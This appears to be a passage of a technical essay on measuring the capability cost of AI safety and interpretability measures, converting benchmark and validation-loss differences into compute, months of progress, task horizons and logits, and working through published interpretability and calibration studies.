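With α = −0.06 and a validation loss 1% higher, this is 1.01^(−16.7), or 0.85. The modification therefore raises the loss as much as losing 15% of the compute would. To offset this, the lab would need about 18% more compute, if the modified model improves with compute at the same rate.

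For small changes, the share of compute lost is about x/|α|, so an exponent near zero turns a small rise in validation loss into a large amount of compute:

| Rise in validation loss | Compute lost, α = −0.05 | α = −0.06 | α = −0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| 2% | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| 5% | 62% | 56% | 50% |

The simple power law also implies that validation loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. A more realistic formula adds an irreducible loss, L∞:

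L = L∞ + A × C^(−γ).

Suppose a model's validation loss is 3.0, of which 1.8 is irreducible, and γ is 0.15. Near that point, the curve is as steep as a simple power law with α = −0.06, so a 1% rise in loss is again equivalent to losing 15% of the compute. With a thousand times as much compute, the loss is 2.23, of which only 0.43 is reducible. A 1% rise is then equivalent to losing 29% of the compute, though the simple law would still give 15%. A compute equivalent is therefore only meaningful for a stated amount of compute, and small experiments can understate it for large models.

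### The Steerling study

The most thorough attempt to measure an interpretable architecture this way is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026), from the company Guide Labs. It compared language models with and without a "concept module", which sits just before the layer that chooses the next word and rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of three parts. The first part comes from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, the second comes from unlabelled concepts that the model learns, and the third is a residual containing whatever is left. Because the parts are added together, anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed to each word.

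They tested the module on two kinds of model: autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens a block at a time. That makes four families. They trained each family at four levels of compute, spanning three orders of magnitude in all, with four to six model sizes at each level. Smaller models saw more text, to keep compute roughly equal. At each level they fitted a curve to find the lowest achievable validation loss, and then fitted a power law through the four lowest values. A separate fit to all the models gave the irreducible loss. The brackets hold 90% intervals:

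| Family | Exponent α | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax", where the backbone is the model without the interpretability module. Elsewhere they call the offset fixed.

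The exponents don't fit that description. The concept models' exponents are clearly steeper, and the intervals within each pair don't overlap, whereas a module that raised validation loss by the same percentage at every level of compute would leave the exponent unchanged. Taken at face value, the fits imply that the module's penalty shrinks quickly as compute grows. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the concept models' compute equivalent would improve about threefold for autoregressive models and twelvefold for diffusion models, and with enough compute they would overtake the plain ones. The concept models' lower irreducible losses would also favor them at high compute, but the intervals are so wide that both diffusion families could have the same irreducible loss.

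Madsen and colleagues don't believe the steeper slope is real either. The concept library is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the backbone has 10 million, and about 4% in a model with 8 billion. The smallest concept models waste much of their capacity, which raises their validation loss and makes the line through the four points steeper than it should be. This explanation is convincing, but it implies that the penalty shrinks as models grow instead of staying fixed, so the small models are a poor guide to its size in a large one.

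They did train one large concept model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which reached a validation loss of 2.72. The formula with an irreducible loss, fitted only to the small models, had predicted 2.61, and the simple power law 2.25. So the steep exponents do not hold at larger scale. An error of 0.11 is good for such a long extrapolation, but it is 4% of the validation loss, which by the exponents above corresponds to about half the compute. A forecast with that much error can't confirm that an offset is small. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module would test this directly.

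The experiments do support the weaker claim that the penalty shows no sign of growing with scale, but only for this degree of interpretability. In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 88% of the output by the study's measure, which counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts. A stricter architecture could reduce capability more. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, capability fell enough that they put it back.

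### What the benchmark average hides

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, each of which used two to 16 times as much compute, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the others on average and that its interpretability "does not come at the cost of capability".

The gaps are very uneven. LLaDA 8B makes a useful comparison because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. A negative gap means that Steerling-8B did better, and the logits don't allow for guessing:

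| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3% | 45.9% | −6.4 | −0.26 |
| PIQA | 75.9% | 73.6% | −2.3 | −0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 70.5% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2% | 74.8% | 10.6 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 46.4% | 65.9% | 19.5 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 44.4% | 70.3% | 25.9 | 1.09 |
| Math | 8.0% | 31.4% | 23.4 | 1.66 |
| Average | 51.6% | 61.8% | 10.2 | 0.53 |

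Steerling-8B roughly matches or beats LLaDA on ARC-Challenge science questions and on two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and HellaSwag. It is well behind on a third, WinoGrande, and further behind on broad knowledge and mathematics. No single compute equivalent could describe all of these gaps. The overall gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7% on a different set of six benchmarks.

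The concept module does not explain all of this, because two mistakes in training could have hurt a model without concepts just as much. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the main training run were mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also traced a fall in the MMLU score to a training schedule that masked too much of the text. When they continued from the end of that run for another 10 billion tokens, a schedule with less masking raised MMLU from 29.8% to 41.6%, while heavy masking left it at 28.0%.

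The compute comparison is no more reliable. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. A model from 2026 can therefore outperform one from 2023 with less training compute and still be substantially less capable because of its architecture than it would otherwise have been.

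Guide Labs ran one controlled comparison on Steerling-8B, repeating a short training run with extra phases that teach the model to respond when someone turns a concept up or down. Scores on five benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, with no consistent direction. This is decent evidence that the extra phases do little harm to capability, but both versions contained the concept module, so the comparison doesn't measure the module's own effect.

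### Compute equivalents for safety training

Validation loss suits changes of architecture. It works badly for refusal training, which deliberately changes the text a model produces, so the model may predict ordinary web text less well without being any less able. For such measures a researcher can start from an ability index instead. Ho and colleagues fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

to three families of Meta's Llama models, where b represents the quality of the training method. A capability cost of c units is then worth a share 1 − e^(−c/k) of the compute. The average k was 0.168, which makes a cost of 0.05 units worth 26% of the compute. Using the k of each family separately gives anything from 22% to 34%, and that is before allowing for any error in the 0.05.

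Inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, may be the relevant quantity for whoever pays to run the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's capability while being easier to monitor, and calls the additional compute a "monitorability tax".

### Months behind the frontier

A company worried about its rivals may care more about delay. Dividing a capability cost by the rate at which the best models improve converts it to time. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated this rate at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, a cost of 0.05 units is 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 years, or about 1.1 months (0.9 to 1.3). A leading model with the safety measure would be about as capable as the leading model of a month before.

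Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the original scale and are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's current scale, so 0.05 units is roughly 1.2 points. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Frontier progress may have sped up again since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. The 14-point trend would have given about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval ending just below 174. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so the record rose by 11.5 points in about five months, a rate of 27 points a year.

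| Period | Points a year | Time equivalent of a 1.2-point cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 2.4 months |
| Reasoning models to mid-2026 | 14 | 1.0 month |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | about 27 | about 0.5 months |

The model loses the same amount of ability in each row. The last rate is the least certain, because it comes from only two scores and the interval for Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide. The older rates also depend on the analysis. An earlier Epoch AI study dated the change of pace to April 2024 and found rates of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Using those rates would change the first row from 2.4 months to 1.8.

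A cost in months is useful for deciding when to release a model, but it makes a poor long-term standard. If a company limited the delay to one month, the loss of ability it allowed would double whenever progress doubled in speed. Published costs in months also need a date, since a "one-month" cost from 2023 would be well under a month today. The figure covers only lost ability and excludes the weeks a lab spends applying and testing the safety measure, which Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax.

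### Shorter tasks

Someone deciding what work to give an AI agent needs to know which jobs it can finish. Ho and colleagues related their scale to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

Lowering capability by 0.05 multiplies the horizon by e^(−3.69 × 0.05), or 0.83, so the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing falls by 17%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. The same drop in capability would reduce it to about 1 hour 54 minutes.

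The same change can be expressed as time. A 17% cut is a little over a quarter of a doubling. METR (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the cut would equal 1.9 months. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies a doubling time of about four months, which gives 1.1 months, the same as before.

The 17% difference is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. For GPT-5, the formula predicts a horizon of about three hours, a third longer than METR's own figure, and that error is bigger than the effect of the safety measure. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the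 horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every human time is too long by the same factor, so are the horizons before and after the safety measure, and the difference between them is still 17%. For the same reason, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and compress the scale. The published data were not enough to test this.

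There may be no reliable time horizon to start from for the best current models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the rest of its title.

The formula can also mislead when a safety measure affects only some skills. If a model lost ability only in chemistry, its index score would fall and the formula would predict a shorter time horizon. But its performance on METR's tasks would not change, because they mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Running both versions of the model on the tasks themselves is safer than comparing separate estimates of their horizons, which are very rough. For example, the upper limit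 for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the estimate.

### A geometric definition

Compute, months and task length all measure a loss after training has caused it. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a quantity that a developer could in principle calculate before training, to decide which capabilities need protecting.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, v, and that each capability has a direction too, the one in which its score rises fastest. The tax rate is the squared length of v's projection onto the space that the capability directions span:

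τ = ‖Pv‖²,

where P is the projection. It runs from 0, when safety is at right angles to every capability, to 1, when it lies entirely among them. With one capability at an angle α to safety (an angle here, not the exponent above), τ is cos²α. If training can move the point by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain S for a given change in capability K is

S = K cos α + sin α √(B² − K²).

Suppose the angle is 120°, so τ is 0.25. Training can then improve safety by 0.87B while holding capability constant (K = 0), which is 87% of the maximum possible gain. Achieving the maximum would reduce capability by 0.5B.

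At an angle of 60°, τ is also 0.25 because squaring removes the sign, but the move that gains the most safety raises capability by 0.5B. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's equations, however, τ is also 1 when the safety and capability directions coincide, and the two then rise together. A developer would need the angle as well as the tax rate to know whether to expect a loss or a gain.

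One advantage of the definition is that the tax rate for a single capability is the same in percentage points or logits, because changing the unit changes how fast the capability score rises but not the direction in which it rises fastest. However, τ does not measure how much ability is lost. It also depends on how one measures distance in the model's internal space, which is itself a choice of scale.

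Young divides the tax into two parts. One is irreducible and comes from the tasks themselves, as when knowledge of chemistry is also knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. The other arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some of them overlap by accident. If the features are packed randomly, the second part averages m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. With 100 capabilities, it would be 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and half that in one with 8,192. The tax would then be an engineering problem if it shrank as models grew, but a real conflict between safety and capability if it levelled off.

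All this holds only if the model represents safety and capability as straight directions, training changes the model only slightly, and average behaviour is what matters. The theory doesn't cover the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. Young shows that several earlier results fit the geometry but doesn't count them as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. The real test would be to measure the angles in a model before applying the safety training, and see whether the capabilities that get worse are the ones the theory predicted.

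## A published calibration tradeoff worked through step by step

Most papers on capability costs publish little besides average scores. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) is a good example to work through because it reports many averages, for both accuracy and confidence calibration.

### The design and the scores

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow requests and avoid harmful answers. Hu and colleagues call all of this alignment training "instruction tuning". They compared base models from three families (Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1) with the tuned versions that the same companies released. The comparison measures the combined effect of this training, so it can't isolate the effect of the safety part.

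These are the results on MMLU-Pro, with confidence calibration measured by expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
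| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Confidence calibration got worse in all eight models, while accuracy rose in four and fell in four. The tuned Gemma-3-12B answered about 40% of questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 93%.

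### Converting the changes in accuracy

Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses blindly should score about 10%. With a guessing floor c, the log-odds of solving a question without guessing are

ln((p − c)/(1 − p)),

where p is the score as a fraction. For the base Gemma-3-4B, this is ln(0.179/0.721), or −1.393. For the tuned version it is ln(0.198/0.702), or −1.266, so the model gained 0.128 logits. Here are the changes for all eight models, with and without the floor:

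| Model | Points | Logits, 10% floor | Logits, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | +3.0 | +1.287 | +0.272 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +1.9 | +0.128 | +0.093 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −2.6 | −0.128 | −0.107 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.6 | −0.073 | −0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.6 | −0.041 | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +0.042 | +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | −0.024 | −0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +0.276 | +0.219 |

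Gemma-3-4B's gain of 1.9 points and Gemma-3-12B's loss of 2.6 points are the same size in logits. The smaller model starts closer to the floor, where one point equals about 0.070 logits, compared with 0.048 for the larger model. If the calculation leaves out the floor, the 12B model's change is larger. The third decimal place means little. With the two-decimal scores in the paper's appendix, both changes come to 0.12 logits.

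### A score too close to guessing

Gemma-3-1B appears to have gained ten times as much as Gemma-3-4B. Its base version scored only 1.2 points above the assumed floor and its tuned version 4.2 points above, so its success rate, corrected for guessing, more than tripled. That increase depends almost entirely on the floor being exactly 10%.

The floor is a little higher. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, report that 83% of the benchmark's 12,032 questions have ten options and that the average is 9.47. The other 17% must average about 6.9 options, which puts the guessing rate at 10.8% or more. With a floor of 10.8%, Gemma-3-1B's gain becomes 2.2 logits. The base model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the model may have been only guessing, and its log-odds would then have no finite value.

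The same three-point rise could therefore be 0.27, 1.29, 2.2 logits or more. We can safely conclude only that the base model scored close to chance and the tuned one scored somewhat better. The other models score far enough above the floor that its exact value matters much less. Raising the floor to 10.8% changes Gemma-3-4B's gain to 0.132 logits and Gemma-3-12B's loss to 0.130.

A researcher with results for each question could avoid the approximation. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard also assumed ten options when it adjusted MMLU-Pro scores for guessing. In the leaderboard's forum thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic proposed adjusting each group of questions by its own number of options, and the leaderboard's staff agreed that this was a good approach. In a three-parameter item response model, this approach means setting each item's floor to one divided by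 its number of options.

### How certain the changes are

Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Readers can calculate an unpaired interval from the averages and the number of questions, but it is usually too wide for comparing two versions of one model. A paired interval would require knowing which questions each version got right.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, used this workaround on the published MMLU scores of nine models. Even though MMLU has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

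On MMLU-Pro, the unpaired margin is between 1.1 and 1.3 points for every model in the table except Gemma-3-1B, where it is 0.8. The Gemma and Llama scores changed by more than their margins, but the three Qwen scores did not. In logits, Gemma-3-12B lost between 0.07 and 0.19, and Gemma-3-27B lost between 0.02 and 0.13. These intervals overlap too much to show that the 12B model lost more ability than the 27B.

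Publishing the correlation between the two versions' results would have helped. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that a reader can calculate the paired error from that correlation and the two separate errors. If the correlation were 0.7, the margin for Gemma-3-12B would shrink from 1.2 to 0.7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when researchers pair the results and average over repeated answers.

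### What the averages can't provide

The log-odds of an average score are not an estimate of ability, because the questions differ in difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 1,000 open models' results on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The questions' difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, about twice that of the models' abilities. If the difficulties of MMLU-Pro's questions had the same standard deviation and every question had a discrimination of 1, Gemma-3-12B's loss of 0.128 in the log-odds of its average score would correspond to a loss of about 0.22 in ability.

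Averages also can't show whether a model got worse at some kinds of question and better at others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four main dimensions along which models differ on MMLU-Pro. These seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step quantitative work and simple recall, more than school subjects. Instruction tuning could easily improve one of them and harm another.

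Scores on the paper's other benchmarks suggest that something like this happened to Gemma-3-12B. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by 2.6 points, but its score rose from 16.3% to 55.8% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and from 54.3% to 63.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. A reader who saw only the MMLU-Pro result would conclude that tuning had made the model less able.

The test format may also have contributed to the loss. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 19% higher on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned before answering. A test that has models pick an option straight away may understate the ability of a tuned model that would normally reason first.

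To estimate the change in ability properly, a researcher would need a file listing every question, its number of options and whether each version of the model got it right. They would also need other models' results on the same questions to estimate how difficult each question is. The OpenEval archive has results from 122 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, about a twelfth of the benchmark.

Researchers need the models' answer probabilities to calculate ECE, and these probabilities can also be used in item response models. Takayama and Shimizu developed one that combines right-or-wrong results with the probability a model gives to the correct option. In their simulations, adding models with probability data improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. However, the method assumes that both kinds of data have the same average for a given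 ability, and instruction tuning breaks this assumption.

Suppose two models each get 40% of ten-option questions right. The base model gives its favourite option a probability of 40% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, while the tuned model gives its favourite 93%. On average, the base model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the tuned model gives it 38%. Measuring ability by these probabilities would show a large gain when only confidence had changed. Scoring answers as right or wrong is better for this comparison.

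### Merging the two versions

Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost confidence calibration by merging, which means blending the base model's weights with the tuned model's. This takes no further training. They varied the tuned model's share from 10% to 90% and tried three ways of blending. The table compares the tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a merge that is 90% tuned:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, merged | ECE, tuned | ECE, merged |
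|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 32.4% | 0.320 | 0.080 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0.191 | 0.064 |
| MATH, hardest level | 19.9% | 15.3% | – | – |
| IFEval | 73.0% | 39.2% | – | – |

On the first two benchmarks, the merged model has higher accuracy and lower ECE than the tuned one. On MMLU-Pro, it matches the tuned model's accuracy and has a lower ECE. These comparisons don't require a common scale because the merged model is at least as good on both metrics each time.

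The gains in accuracy are less certain than the improvement in ECE. On BIG-Bench Hard, the merged model gained only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The gain on GPQA is larger, but even the largest version of that benchmark has only 546 questions, so the unpaired margin of error is more than five points. The safer conclusion is that merging reduced ECE by well over half on these benchmarks with no visible loss of accuracy.

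The evidence for a gain in accuracy is stronger for Gemma-3-12B. On MMLU-Pro, a merge that was 40% tuned scored 44.3% with an ECE of 0.22, while the tuned model scored 39.8% with an ECE of 0.53. All nine merges made with the main blending method scored higher than the tuned model, although picking the best of several merges after seeing the results can exaggerate a gain.

The last two rows of the Llama table show the loss from merging. The merged model's score fell by almost half on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as writing at least 400 words. Once instruction following counts as a capability, neither model is better on everything. The merge might suit someone who needs reliable confidence scores for multiple-choice answers, but it would make a poor assistant. The loss was smaller for Gemma-3-27B. A merge with the same share scored three points lower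 on IFEval and matched or beat the tuned model's accuracy on the other four benchmarks.

Merging also undid some of the safety training. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model avoids toxic text, the tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4, but mixing in just 10% of the base model lowered the score to 58.2. In Hu and colleagues' table, all nine Qwen2.5-7B merges scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below their base model on ToxiGen. Differences that small could be chance, but they don't quite support the paper's claim that no merged model is less safe than the public base model.

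### A method that trains for better confidence

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, report both accuracy and ECE for a method called CALM. CALM trains a model to answer correctly and to spread its probability over more options, which counteracts overconfidence. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, on general instructions and tested it on 2,000 four-option questions. Its ECE improved from 0.178 to 0.105, and its accuracy fell from 66.80% to 64.45%.

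With a guessing floor of 25%, that fall of 2.35 points is 0.126 logits, almost the same as Gemma-3-12B's loss. But the unpaired margin is 2.9 points, so we can't rule out that accuracy stayed the same. Repeating the training suggests that the loss may be larger. Over three runs with different random seeds, accuracy averaged 61.9% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On five other benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

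The loss also depends on how Jin and colleagues chose the training settings. They picked the settings with the lowest ECE that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level, which for this model allowed a drop of up to 13 points. A stricter limit could have led to a smaller loss of accuracy and a smaller improvement in ECE.

The measured capability cost also depends on when training stops. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tracked RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. Accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. The same training run could therefore support a claim of no capability cost or of a substantial one.

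Temperature scaling is a much simpler alternative. It divides a finished model's option scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its choice of answer, so accuracy stays the same. When Jin and colleagues chose the constant using questions like those in the test, ECE fell to 0.022, far better than the 0.175 CALM achieved even when trained on such questions. When they chose it using general instructions, ECE rose to 0.251. Losing some capability to improve calibration may therefore be justified only if developers don't know what questions users will ask.

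It is harder to say whether CALM is better than merging. Merging reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on MMLU-Pro by more than CALM reduced Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B's on its own test, with no loss of accuracy. But the two teams started from different tuned models and used different questions. The five extra benchmarks that Jin and colleagues ran also did not include instruction following, where merging did the most harm. To compare the methods, someone would have to apply both to the same model and run the same tests.

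### A reporting template

Miller recommends that papers comparing two models publish the difference in scores, its standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the models' results. A claim about capability cost also needs to cover the safety side and the choice of scale. This is how the report would look for instruction tuning in Gemma-3-12B, based on the published averages:

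| Field | Result | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Base model and released tuned version | A control without the safety part of the training |
| Raw scores | MMLU-Pro, 12,032 questions: 42.4% to 39.8% | Other test formats |
| Paired interval | Unavailable; unpaired, a loss of 1.4 to 3.8 points | Questions lost and gained |
| Ability change | Log-odds of the average: −0.128 (−0.19 to −0.07) | A fitted ability for each version |
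| Linking method | None; one benchmark | Shared items or models, to compare with other benchmarks |
| Safety change | ECE 0.02 to 0.53 (worse); ToxiGen 43.2 to 86.4 (better) | Intervals for both |
| Checks passed | Still a loss in points and logits, and with a floor of 0, 10% or 10.8% | Differential item functioning; prediction of held-out results |
| Unit chosen | Logits, with a 10% guessing floor | A floor for each question |

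The safety row has two results because tuning made the model's confidence less reliable and its text less toxic.

A reader who comes across a claim that some safety measure has a "two-point cost" can ask:

- What was the starting score, and how close was it to the guessing floor or the maximum?
- How many questions were there, and how many did the model lose and gain?
- Did anything besides the safety measure change between the two versions?
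- Did the marking count refusals as wrong answers?
- Which abilities did the researchers leave untested, and did any topic account for most of the loss?
- How much did safety improve, and did any other safety result get worse?
- Did the researchers choose the benchmark, training settings and stopping point before they saw the results?
- Would the conclusion be different in logits, and if so, which unit suits the decision at hand?
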